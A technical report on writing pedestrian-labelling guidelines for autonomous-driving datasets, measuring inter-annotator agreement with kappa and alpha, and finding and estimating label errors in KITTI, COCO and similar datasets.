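Cappi and colleagues recommend that experts check the dataset for ambiguous data, and that the annotation procedure state that such data exist and how to handle them. They prefer labelling these data by hand because that makes it easier to discuss the right label with experts. If software does the labelling, they recommend checking how the whole process treats ambiguous cases. They also recommend that each label be traceable to the person who gave it, and that every change to the dataset be justified and logged.

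These recommendations are a useful checklist, but they don't resolve the hardest cases. Cappi and colleagues define an accurate label as one that matches the true value, and they acknowledge that even experts find some data difficult to label accurately. They do not say who decides such cases or how a test should score them. They also recommend giving annotators data in random order, because a long run of near-identical images can bias their judgement. But random order separates neighbouring frames, which annotators often need to tell whether a blurred figure is walking or riding. Assigning whole short sequences at random is a workable compromise.

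### When more rules produce more mistakes

Each round of revision tends to add rules. Schwirten and colleagues claim that a longer guide produces new errors, but they do not test this. Vats and colleagues provide some evidence that people break even short guidelines. They found Waymo images in which the labels violate Waymo's own rules. In one scene, the labels follow the rule that small carried items belong to the pedestrian, but a moment later they do not. These examples do not show how common such lapses are.

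Because of the inconsistencies, Vats and colleagues prepared their own test set of 101 images from 55 scenes, with labels that strictly follow the rules. They then had several AI models mark the pedestrians, giving each model the single word "Pedestrian", a condensed version of the rules, or the full text. The scores are the average IoU between the model's outline and the reference, multiplied by 100.

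| Model | One word | Condensed rules | Full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM | 75 | 21 | 20 |
| LISA-13B | 67 | 41 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68 | 71 | 69 |

The first two models handle only short phrases well, so the collapse in their scores is weak evidence about human readers. Gemini 2.5, which can handle long texts, scored three points higher with the condensed rules but only one point higher with the full ones. Both the effect and the test set are small. The full rules were also only about a page long, so the result may not apply to the 140-page guidelines that an expert described to Saeeda and colleagues.

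The same researchers also built a system that selects the rules relevant to each image and has a second model check the result against them. It scored 81, twelve points more than plain Gemini 2.5. Selecting rules and cropping the image accounted for about five of those points, and the checking for the rest. The system selected eight rules per image from a list that was probably not much longer, so selection alone may have added little. A similar tool for human annotators would display the bicycle rules only when somebody marks a person near a bicycle. A trial with people would be needed to find out whether that reduces mistakes.

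Shortening a guide can make its rules ambiguous. When a pedestrian pushes a bicycle, Waymo's original rule excludes the bicycle from the label. The condensed version excludes pushed items "from the pedestrian class", which a hurried annotator could take to exclude the person as well. Any summary needs the same trial labelling as the full text.

Research on machine labelling has begun to treat the guideline as the specification that the output must meet. Vats and colleagues argue that an outline can be accurate to the pixel and still be wrong if it ignores the labelling rules. *CorrMem* (2026) uses the same Waymo rules as Vats and colleagues and proposes a memory of earlier corrections to keep later labels consistent. Ma and colleagues tested how well software can label objects from the nuScenes class descriptions and a few example images, without any labelled lidar data. Their best method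 reached a mean average precision of 25.4, compared with 12.1 for a baseline, which is still far too low to replace annotators. Vats and colleagues add that ambiguous or conflicting instructions make their own system less stable. People therefore still have to define categories such as "pedestrian" when software does the labelling.

### What practitioners report

Engineers find it hard to derive labelling requirements from vehicle requirements. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) draws on seven group interviews with 19 specialists at five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. One interviewee could estimate from the vehicle's functions roughly how accurate perception had to be, but not how precise the annotation had to be, because that depends on how the software works. Developers have to translate one into the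 other, and information is lost in the process. Another interviewee asked whether recognising 99% of the boxes would be good enough, and whether finding every object would be acceptable if half the detections were false.

Interviewees also described categories that seemed obvious until annotators had to apply them. One team labelled whether other vehicles were "in our lane". During a lane change, the annotators no longer knew which lane counted as ours, and double lane lines also confused them. "Lane" needed the same kind of boundary rule as "pedestrian".

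Several participants found it unrealistic to write a complete specification at the start. One company defines more classes than it currently needs so that it can combine them differently later. Another participant explained that the classes and accuracy levels had to develop through repeated experiments with the annotation supplier. These accounts support the cycle of trial and revision, but they are only the experiences of people the researchers reached largely through Swedish industry contacts. Later interviews by Saeeda and colleagues produced similar complaints about unclear and changing instructions.

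An interviewee with experience of customers' annotation orders described clients who provide well-written requirements, including the precision they want, and then send the recordings. When the team looks at the data, it finds the requirements "basically impossible to meet". A trial of a few hundred labels on the client's recordings, before anyone signs a contract, would reveal this.

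## Measuring how far annotators agree

A trial labelling shows whether a guideline works only if someone measures how often the annotators agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of objects to which two annotators assign the same class. It is misleading when most objects belong to one class, as in street recordings where most people are pedestrians, because annotators will then often agree by chance. Two common coefficients, kappa and alpha, correct for chance agreement.

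### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two annotators sort the same 100 people into pedestrians and riders.

| | Second annotator: pedestrian | Second annotator: rider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: pedestrian | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| First annotator: rider | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pedestrians and 8 riders, so raw agreement is 88%. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, compares this figure with chance:

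κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned classes at random but kept their own proportions, here 86% pedestrians and 14% riders. Both would choose "pedestrian" for 0.86 × 0.86, or 74% of the people, and "rider" for 0.14 × 0.14, or 2%, so Pₑ is about 0.76. Kappa is then 0.12 / 0.24, or about 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

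Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of label pairs that differ, here 0.12. Dₑ is the share expected to differ if all the labels were pooled and paired at random. The two annotators gave 200 labels, 172 "pedestrian" and 28 "rider", so the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ is 2 × 172 × 28 / (200 × 199), or 0.242. Alpha is therefore also about 0.50. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, even if some of them did not receive every object.

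Neither coefficient shows the direction of the disagreement. If the first annotator had chosen "pedestrian" and the second "rider" in all 12 disputed cases, raw agreement and alpha would not change, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.52. But an even split suggests slips or unclear images, while a one-sided split suggests the annotators read the guideline differently. Whoever runs the trial should look at the table of answers as well as the coefficient.

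### Why a rare class lowers the coefficient

If two annotators each labeled 86% of people as pedestrians at random, they would agree on about 76 people in 100. These annotators agreed on 88, which is 12 of the 24 possible agreements beyond chance. If they had agreed on 44 pedestrians and 44 riders and split the other 12 evenly, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. If they had agreed on 86 pedestrians and 2 riders, with the same even split, kappa would be 0.18.

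Kappa is lower because few cyclists passed, but the low value also reflects a real weakness in the labels for the rare class. The first annotator called 14 people riders, and the second confirmed only 8 of them, or 57%. For pedestrians the figure is 80 of 86, or 93%. These two percentages are often more useful to the owner of a requirement than kappa. If scored like a detector against the first, the second annotator would only just meet the 93% requirement, which matters when choosing that figure.

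### Five annotators on the same people

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues measured agreement on images from six public driving datasets. Five annotators recorded attributes of people and vehicles that already had bounding boxes. All five labelled a shared set, planned as 5,400 people and 3,000 vehicles, and one annotator labelled each remaining object. One attribute, means of transport, is close to the classes in a pedestrian requirement. Its values are pedestrian, bicycle, wheelchair, personal mobility device (such as an electric scooter) and unknown.

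For more than two annotators, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, in which Pₒ is the average share of annotator pairs that agree. Five annotators form ten pairs. A unanimous vote scores 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.6 because six of the ten pairs agree, and a 3–2 split scores 0.4.

| Attribute | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of transport | 95% | 69% | 0.84 |
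| Age (adult or child) | 95% | 91% | 0.42 |
| Vehicle type | 91% | 59% | 0.78 |
| Type of car | 70% | 31% | 0.56 |
| Vehicle colour | 70% | 19% | 0.64 |

Annotators had 95% observed agreement on both age and means of transport, but the kappa for age is half as high because over 90% of the people were adults. Only about 1% were children, so the 95% is weak evidence that annotators can label children reliably enough to support a separate requirement for detecting them.

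The vote tally for means of transport covers 5,842 people. All five annotators agreed on 5,336 of them (91%). Most of the 506 disagreements involved the answer "unknown". Excluding everyone who received an "unknown" vote leaves 5,343 people, and the annotators disagreed on only 130 of them (2.4%). They disagreed far more often about whether the image was clear enough than about the class itself. For these disputed cases, the guideline needs a rule on doubtful objects more than a better definition of "pedestrian".

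In one image, four annotators labelled one person a pedestrian and another a cyclist, and the fifth swapped the two labels. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider this a clear mistake, and the annotator may have mixed up the two boxes. The swap counts as two disputes, although neither person was hard to classify. Of the 130 disputes, 114 were 4–1 splits. The researchers attribute most 4–1 splits to errors and most 3–2 splits to unclear boundaries between classes. That is plausible, but it rests on looking at examples, and a lone dissenter can be right. The tally also doesn't break disputes down by the classes confused, so the share between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" remains unknown.

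Disagreement about means of transport ranged from 2.4% in nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, to 11.8% in KITTI. These rates don't directly compare how ambiguous the images are, because 22% of the people in KITTI were cyclists, which leaves more room for confusion, while about 97% of those in nuImages were pedestrians. The shared KITTI set was also planned at only 60 people, and seven disputes among 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 22%.

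The results also cover only people who are easy to see, because the researchers excluded anyone whose box covered fewer than 6,000 pixels, which is about the area of a box 55 pixels wide and 110 high. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall is 110 pixels high at about 32 m but only 44 at 80 m, so agreement is probably lower near the far end of the 80 m requirement.

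Published scales for judging agreement coefficients vary. Fleiss regarded a kappa above 0.75 as excellent, while *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) cites alpha benchmarks of 0.67 for good agreement and 0.8 for very good. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call Fleiss' limits arbitrary. A coefficient is more useful for comparing two versions of a guideline on the same objects than for rating agreement as good or excellent.

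### When annotators must first find the object

Annotators of street images draw their own boxes instead of classifying a given list of people. Measuring their agreement therefore requires deciding which boxes mark the same object and how to count an object that only one annotator marked. The 2019 paper on Krippendorff's alpha compared pixels, recording whether each one lay inside a box. This method accounts for missed objects, but it cannot distinguish separate boxes around two people standing close together from one wide box around both.

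Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, match the boxes first and then compute alpha. For each image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the IoU for every pair of boxes from different annotators and discard pairs below a threshold, such as 0.5.
2. Accept the remaining pairs one at a time, starting with the highest IoU. Pairs with the same class take precedence over pairs with different classes. This produces groups that contain at most one box from each annotator.
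3. Make a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each group. If an annotator saw the image but has no box in the group, enter "no object". If the annotator never received the image, leave the cell blank, and it will not count.
4. Compute alpha from the table, treating "no object" as another class, and average the results over all images.

Suppose the street frame from the first section contains four parked vehicles as well as the five people. Both annotators mark the vehicles and the three walkers, but they disagree about the class of the person wheeling the bicycle. For the person behind the van, one annotator boxes the legs and the other boxes the estimated body, and the two boxes have an IoU of 0.4. They do not match at a threshold of 0.5, so each gets its own column, and the table has ten columns. The first two entries below stand for the seven columns of vehicles and walkers.

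| | Four vehicles | Three walkers | Person with bicycle | Box round legs | Box round body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | vehicle | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | no object |
| Second annotator | vehicle | pedestrian | rider | no object | pedestrian |

The annotators agree in seven of ten columns, and alpha is 0.54. Changing the threshold to 0.3 merges the last two columns without changing any labels, so the annotators agree in eight of nine columns and alpha rises to 0.81.

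How alpha is averaged over images also matters. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst give every image equal weight so that one frame with 100 objects does not outweigh 100 frames with one object each. They treat alpha pooled over all images as a secondary figure. But a miss rate counts every pedestrian once, so the pooled figure is weighted more like the requirement. Alpha can also be erratic for a single image with few objects. Without the four vehicles, the street frame would score −0.14 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at 0.3. Reporting both figures is safer.

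### Choosing the overlap threshold

On a set of historical document pages, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found an alpha of 0.94 at an IoU threshold of 0.1, 0.90 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 0.9. A low threshold mainly tests whether annotators marked the same objects, while a high one tests how closely their outlines match. The annotators therefore agreed on which elements were on the page but not on their exact edges.

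The paper suggests deriving the threshold from the data. It compares boxes that different annotators drew on the same image with boxes from different images, which overlap only by chance, and finds the IoU at which a pair is equally likely to come from either source. In LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs, this IoU was about 0.51 for large objects, 0.25 for medium ones and 0.02 for small ones. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is therefore too strict for small objects such as distant pedestrians. If two annotators' boxes are the same size but offset sideways by 5 pixels, the IoU is 0.78 for boxes 40 pixels wide and 0.5 for boxes 15 pixels wide.

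People don't judge boxes by IoU. In *Humans Disagree With the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error* (Strafforello, Rajasekart et al., 2022), more than 70 participants compared pairs of boxes with the same IoU, one too small for the object and one too large. They preferred the large box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and generally accepted large boxes even at 0.3. Most participants came from the researchers' own circle, but the result fits the case of the legs behind the van.

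Any threshold reduces a continuous difference to a yes or no. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) argues that this discards information about how severe a disagreement is. The simplest remedy is to publish the spread of IoU values. *RipBench* (2026) does this for images of rip currents, which flow away from a beach. Of 600 pairs of boxes drawn by two experts, 98.3% had an IoU of at least 0.5, but only 67.8% reached 0.75.

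### Repeated boxes in lidar data

A lidar box has a length, width, height and heading, so annotators can disagree in more ways than they can on an image. They also have to estimate the sides of the object that the laser did not reach.

For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), labellers with lidar experience relabelled five sequences from Waymo's open dataset three times. Twelve people produced about 2,300 labels, one for each tracked object. Their boxes were less consistent than the researchers had expected. The comparison excluded boxes that had almost no counterpart in the existing labels, so it measured agreement on the shape and position of objects but not on whether an object was present.

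Boxes that look alike can still have a modest IoU. In *LATTE* (2019), which presents a tool for labelling lidar data, volunteers labelled the same objects. In a few selected samples, their boxes looked very similar, but the IoU between pairs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. KITTI's published boxes had an average IoU of 0.86 with those of the researchers' own expert.

Differences in centimetres are easier to relate to driving. Kognic's *Annotating sensor data or reality* describes an experiment in which different annotators labelled the same highway lidar sequence twice. They very rarely differed by more than 30 cm on a vehicle's width or height, but differed by up to 80 cm on its length, which is hard to judge from behind. Kognic sells annotation and does not give the number of vehicles, so these figures are only a rough guide.

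If one annotator's box for a car is 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and a second annotator's box is 80 cm longer, their IoU is 0.85. If the second box is also 30 cm wider and higher, the IoU falls to 0.61, below a threshold of 0.7. There is less margin for pedestrians. If two boxes each cover 0.6 m by 0.6 m of ground, a shift of 15 cm both forwards and sideways reduces their IoU to 0.39.

Agreement also depends on how many laser points hit the object. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a set of recordings from roadside sensors, compared boxes that annotators drew independently for different lidars in four car sequences. The boxes were consistent, even for sensors with fewer beams. But when fewer than 40 points hit a target, the researchers could not reliably determine its size, position and heading from a single scan, so they removed such frames from the benchmark. Agreement measured on such data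 is a poor guide to agreement on distant pedestrians, who may return only a handful of points.

### Designing a double-annotation study

In a double-annotation study, at least two people label the same data independently. Two annotators per object are enough to estimate how often people disagree, but when they differ, nobody can tell which of them is unusual. Five annotators make it possible to distinguish a single dissenter from a real division. A budget of 1,000 labels covers either 500 objects with two labels each or 200 objects with five. The first option gives a better estimate of overall agreement, and the second shows which objects are contentious.

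Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst simulated between 2 and 18 annotators, with errors modelled on real ones. Alpha rose with the number of annotators and levelled off after about six to eight, so a score from two annotators is not directly comparable with one from eight. Alpha was also higher when five of six annotators shared a convention than when the six were split evenly between two conventions. In their earlier paper, *Label Convergence* (2024), they advise giving annotators roughly equal shares of the work so that no single convention dominates.

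To find annotators who deviate from the rest, testers can compute alpha with and without each annotator. The difference is the annotator's "vitality", the term used in the 2019 paper. A negative value is a reason to talk to the annotator rather than discard their work, because they may be the only one following the guideline.

The main sample should consist of whole images chosen at random, including images whose existing labels show nobody. If annotators only receive existing boxes, the study can't reveal missed people. *Label Convergence* criticises a re-annotation of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, for selecting images that contain at least one of five classes. Selecting images this way tends to overlook objects missing from the original labels. The rare cases that a trial set has to include belong in a second sample, reported separately, because adding them to the random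 sample would distort the overall rate.

The shared images should also be spread over the whole project. Fernández Llorca and colleagues' tool gave annotators the shared objects first, soon after training, so the results don't cover fatigue or habits that developed later. Annotators can also be inconsistent with themselves. For *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), seven experts drew boxes in the same night scene, and the boxes varied noticeably between experts and between frames annotated by the same expert. Giving each annotator some images again weeks later measures this inconsistency directly.

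Annotators should not see each other's answers, because accepting a box is easier than finding an object, and a proposed class can sway the person who checks it. In *RipBench*, two experts each relabelled 200 frames that the other had labelled, without seeing the original labels. They had already settled which frames contained a rip current, so the study measures agreement on the outline only. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled their images, a second annotator sometimes drew a new box round an object that already had one. Experts then reviewed overlapping pairs and merged the duplicates. Otherwise, each duplicate could count as an object that only one person had seen.

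A simple test for copied labels is to look for pairs of boxes with an IoU of exactly 1.0, because two people hardly ever draw the same box to the pixel. *Label Convergence* reports a suspicious number of such pairs in the re-annotated COCO labels, but none in three datasets that several people had labelled under one guideline.

Annotators may still train together beforehand. Fernández Llorca and colleagues projected 15 images from each dataset. The annotators wrote their answers on paper, compared them and discussed the differences, and the coordinator's team added the resulting rules to the guideline. If such rules are not written down, the study measures the agreement of that group, and another group may not reproduce it.

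Agreement measured on a sample is an estimate. For the 100 people in the worked example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93% for raw agreement and from about 0.26 to 0.75 for kappa. Halving the width of these intervals takes a sample about four times as large. To get a 95% interval for alpha, testers can draw images from the sample at random, with replacement, recompute alpha, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results. They should draw whole recordings rather than single frames, because 50 frames of one cyclist are not 50 independent cases. Estimates for rare groups are especially uncertain. If annotators agree on all 30 people wheeling bicycles in a sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%.

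Even a large sample doesn't show which of the remaining labels are doubtful. If testers double-label 6% of the objects, the other 94% still have one label each. The measured agreement rate applies to them only if they resemble the sample in distance, lighting and location.

### When annotators agree and are all wrong

Annotators who share their training or guideline also share its mistakes, like the eleven people who follow a poor instruction and mark the poster as a pedestrian. Lidar can cause a less obvious shared error, because it scans the scene bit by bit and so records different parts of a moving object at different times. Kognic calculates that two cars approaching each other at 30 m/s each come 6 m closer during a 100 ms scan. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that this effect misplaced boxes in public datasets,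 including Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, by up to 2.5 m, and that fast objects were worst affected. Two annotators who fit a box to the same distorted points would agree closely on the wrong position.

An independent measurement can expose such errors. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) compared manual boxes with a reference vehicle of accurately known size and position. The manual boxes scored an AP of 99.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but only 67.6 at 0.7, so they were good enough to show that the vehicle was there but much less reliable for its exact extent.

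Low agreement doesn't prove that annotators were careless. Radiologists who marked lung nodules in three-dimensional scans reached an alpha of only 0.37 in an analysis by Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, who attribute this to the ambiguity of the images.

For a pedestrian requirement, the most serious gap is that alpha does not account for people whom nobody marked. If both annotators overlook the person behind the van, the matching procedure creates no column for that person, and alpha does not fall. Each annotator is most likely to miss people who are small, dark or half hidden, so the two are likely to miss the same people.

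## Finding label errors and estimating their rate

Finding the people whom every annotator overlooked takes a fresh search of the images. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt and colleagues bought 5,000 hours of work from a crowdsourcing company in India and relabelled about 27,500 images. These came from KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. The work had four stages:

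1. Three annotators in turn put a point on every object that might belong to a given class. Each saw the earlier points and added whatever was missing. The instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
2. Two annotators in turn drew a tight box round each marked object, or corrected the box that was already there.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". The screen proposed the class for which somebody had placed the point. Ambiguous boxes received more votes, up to 44.
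4. Experts removed duplicate boxes, and software adjusted the votes for the annotators' tendency to accept the proposed class.

An object without a point in the first stage rarely gets a box, so the completeness of the labels depends largely on that stage. For most of the Cityscapes images, annotators kept the original boxes and only added objects.

The table counts each new box for which more than half the votes were for the same class. The missed-object rates come from a separate check in which experts searched 600 random images per dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for every visible object.

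| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Change | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels are clearly more complete, but they still miss about one object in nine in KITTI. The true miss rates are probably somewhat higher, because only one expert searched each image and neither column counts objects that the expert overlooked.

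The relabelling also missed some objects that the original annotators had found. In KITTI, 849 boxes existed only in the old labels, and experts judged 594 of them (70%) to be valid. In Pascal VOC the share was 95%. Putting such boxes back lowered the missed-object rate from 6.1% to 3.6% in COCO and from 11.6% to 10.6% in KITTI. Anyone who relabels a test set should therefore compare the new labels with the old ones before discarding the old ones.

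Wrong classes were much rarer than missing objects. An expert checked 200 original labels per dataset and found between one and six that were certainly wrong. The classes in the new labels were no more accurate, and the small differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

To measure how much a proposed class sways annotators, the researchers had 11 annotators judge 1,000 objects from each dataset again without a proposal, which took about twice as long per answer. For COCO's kitchen objects, the average share of votes for the proposed class rose from 73% without the proposal to 90% with it. It rose from 85% to 92% in Pascal VOC and from 83% to 89% in Cityscapes. The statistical adjustment removed more than half of this increase for the kitchen objects and Pascal VOC, but only a tenth for Cityscapes. Annotators showed no such tendency for people in COCO or for KITTI as a whole. That is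 reassuring for a pedestrian requirement, but an average over mostly clear cases is weak evidence about posters or half-hidden cyclists.

### KITTI's error rate under different definitions

Penquitt and colleagues compared the old and new labels and counted three kinds of error. An original box was *missing* if a new box had an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box, and *misplaced* if the best IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. It was *misclassified* if the new and original boxes had an IoU above 0.7 but different classes. They used a loose setting, which included objects of any size on which at least half the annotators agreed, and a strict setting, which required a height of at least 40 pixels and 80% agreement.

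For the same KITTI labels, missing boxes came to 57.4% of the original number of boxes under the loose setting and 2.4% under the strict one. Misplaced boxes came to 18.1% and 5.5%, respectively, and misclassified boxes to 2.6% and 1.2%.

Much of the loose figure reflects a change of convention. KITTI's original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled inside its ignore regions, while the new annotators labelled them. Adding up the researchers' counts for the training and validation images separates the two effects:

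| Area counted | Minimum height | Minimum agreement | Missing boxes | Share of original boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | none | 50% | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Outside ignore regions | none | 50% | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Outside ignore regions | 25 pixels | 50% | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Whole image | 40 pixels | 80% | 961 | 2.4% |
| Outside ignore regions | 40 pixels | 80% | 397 | 1.0% |

About 71% of the "missing" boxes in the first row lie inside ignore regions, so leaving them out follows KITTI's own rule. COCO has a similar problem, because its annotators could mark a dense group with a single box. The relabelling raised the number of labelled carrots from 371 to 2,039, largely by boxing them individually.

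The strict figures can also mislead, because they leave out errors on objects less than 40 pixels high. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.75 m tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 m. For a requirement that covers 80 m, the strict figures would leave out errors on such adults over more than half the range. The strict percentages also divide the errors on tall objects by all the original boxes, including the small ones, which makes the labels look better than they are. A useful error rate applies the requirement's own distance and size limits to both the errors and the boxes.

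The January 2026 version of *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, by Penquitt and colleagues, examines only the pedestrians in KITTI and shows the same dependence. In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, they found 384 errors among people at least 25 pixels tall and outside ignore regions; 228 people had no box and 156 had a badly placed one. They estimated that the original labels missed or misplaced 18% to 49% of pedestrians, depending on the setting, and summarised this as "at least 18%". But the same formula gives about 13% when applied to their counts for people at least 40 pixels tall, with 80% agreement.

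The two studies also relabelled these 1,497 images separately, and one counted 1,567 pedestrians while the other counted 1,469. They asked annotators different questions and may not have filtered the boxes identically, so neither total is necessarily wrong. If a requirement's pass mark depends on a 6% difference in the number of pedestrians, it would be hard to tell from either set whether a system meets it.

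### What the new labels did to detector scores

In their four-dataset study, Penquitt and colleagues scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. The scores below are mean average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The new labels include only objects with at least 80% agreement.

| Detector | KITTI, old | KITTI, new | COCO, old | COCO, new | Cityscapes, old | Cityscapes, new |
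|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 52.4 | 47.2 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

On COCO, scores fell by about four to five points because the new labels include many small objects that the detectors miss. On Cityscapes, scores rose, partly because detections of previously unlabelled objects now counted as correct and partly because the new labels left out uncertain objects.

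The researchers describe the detectors' ranking as largely stable, but KITTI is an exception. RT-DETR led Grounding DINO by 49 points on KITTI's original labels and trailed it by 12 on the new ones. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had all been trained on the original labels, while Grounding DINO detects whatever classes a user names in text. The researchers attribute the reversal to overfitting, meaning the three trained detectors had learned the peculiarities of KITTI's labels.

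The added small objects can't fully explain the drop, since RT-DETR's score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. KITTI had no explicit labelling policy, so the researchers wrote their own after inspecting the dataset. Their rules for boxes and classes probably differ from those the original annotators followed. A system trained under one convention and tested under another can fail for that reason alone, so training and test labels should follow the same version of the guideline.

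### Software that looks for errors

Relabelling everything is expensive, so researchers have built tools that pick out suspicious labels for a person to check. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presented an early one, Fixy, which looks for whole tracks that human labellers missed in lidar recordings. A detector first proposes boxes, and Fixy links those that overlap from one moment to the next. It then compares each track's box volume and speed with the values usual for its class in existing labels. A track that the detector classes as a truck goes near the top of the list for checking if it has a truck's size, moves at a plausible speed and has no human label.

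Kang and colleagues searched 46 scenes from a dataset published by Lyft and found missing labels in 32 of them, although a commercial supplier had labelled the data. Some of the missing vehicles were within 20 m of the car. Among the ten highest-ranked suggestions per scene from their tool, Fixy, 69% were real errors, compared with 39% for the better version of a hand-written rule. Both percentages cover only scenes that contained errors, so an auditor checking all 46 would see a larger share of false alarms.

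Kang and colleagues measured Fixy's recall by exhaustively checking one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data. Fixy found 18 of the scene's 24 missing tracks, or 75%. One scene is weak evidence, but Fixy also found a motorcycle that an earlier expert audit had missed. The motorcycle was visible for only a second because other vehicles hid it the rest of the time.

Later tools work mostly on single images. Penquitt and colleagues tested several of them on four datasets against the errors that relabelling had revealed. The simplest method sends a person every detection that matches no original label. Another sends only those with the highest detector confidence. ObjectLab scores possible omissions, shifted boxes and swapped classes by comparing labels with detections. MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether a detection is right, and loss inspection looks for unusually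 large mismatches between label and detector output. Precision is the share of flagged boxes that were real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that were flagged.

| Method | KITTI precision | KITTI recall | COCO precision | COCO recall | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every unmatched detection | 2% | 100% | 2% | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Sort by confidence | 57% | 62% | 38% | 51% | 28% | 44% |
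| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 35% | 28% | 24% | 39% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 30% | 33% | 24% | 34% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 14% | 31% | 19% | 41% |

Sorting by confidence beat the specialised methods on all three datasets, but a person using it on Cityscapes would check between three and four boxes for each error found and still miss more than half the errors. The results are slightly generous because the researchers chose each cut-off to give the best balance on the test data. Loss inspection used a different detector from the other methods, so its figures are not strictly comparable.

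These tools can't flag a missing label if the underlying detector doesn't detect the object. In their KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues counted 330 errors under the setting they used to compare methods. The detector YOLOX proposed boxes for only 186 of them, even at its lowest confidence threshold, and Cascade R-CNN for 260. When they included smaller people, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

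### Why planted errors gave a better impression

Most earlier tests of tools for finding label errors started with labels that the researchers assumed to be correct and damaged some on purpose, so they knew where every planted error was. Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) ran one such test in *AutoVDC* and then tried their tool on unaltered labels.

A tool from Mercedes-Benz's research arm in North America uses a detector to flag labels that disagree with its own output, then a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether each flagged label is right. The team altered about 30% of the labels in a KITTI test set, split evenly among shifted boxes, swapped classes, deleted boxes and invented ones. After training on errors planted in the same way, the tool reached 94% precision and 92% recall on the altered set. On the unaltered test set it flagged 71 labels,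 and the team confirmed 39 (55%) as errors. Its recall on real errors is unknown because nobody searched the remaining labels.

Precision drops partly because there are fewer errors to find. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a tool with these scores finds 276 of the errors and also flags about 18 correct labels. If only 20 are wrong and the tool is just as accurate on each label, it finds 18 errors and flags about 25 correct labels, so its precision is 43%. Vasa and colleagues also observed that precision fell as they planted fewer errors.

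Planted errors are also easier to find than real ones. Deleting boxes at random from a good set of labels mostly leaves plainly visible people without a box, and a detector will find them. Real omissions are mostly difficult cases, which detectors tend to miss too. The mix of error types also differs, since a quarter of the planted errors were class swaps, but misclassified boxes were by far the rarest kind in all four relabelled datasets.

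Random errors are also easier for the tool to find. Because they follow no pattern, a detector trained on labels that contain them still learns what a pedestrian looks like. But if annotators have consistently left out people on scooters, the detector learns to leave them out too, and its output agrees with the faulty labels. A person working from the guideline could flag such errors, but Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't.

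The vision-language models also did poorly on position. Before any special training, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the swapped classes but only 59% of the shifted boxes. These tests used models available in early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but consistent errors would still be a problem.

### Auditing the labels

Because no tool finds all the errors, its list can't supply an error rate. That takes a random sample, which people search from scratch.

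1. Fix what counts as an error before anyone looks at the labels. The definition should name the guideline version, the maximum distance or minimum size, the treatment of ignore regions and the IoU below which a box is misplaced.

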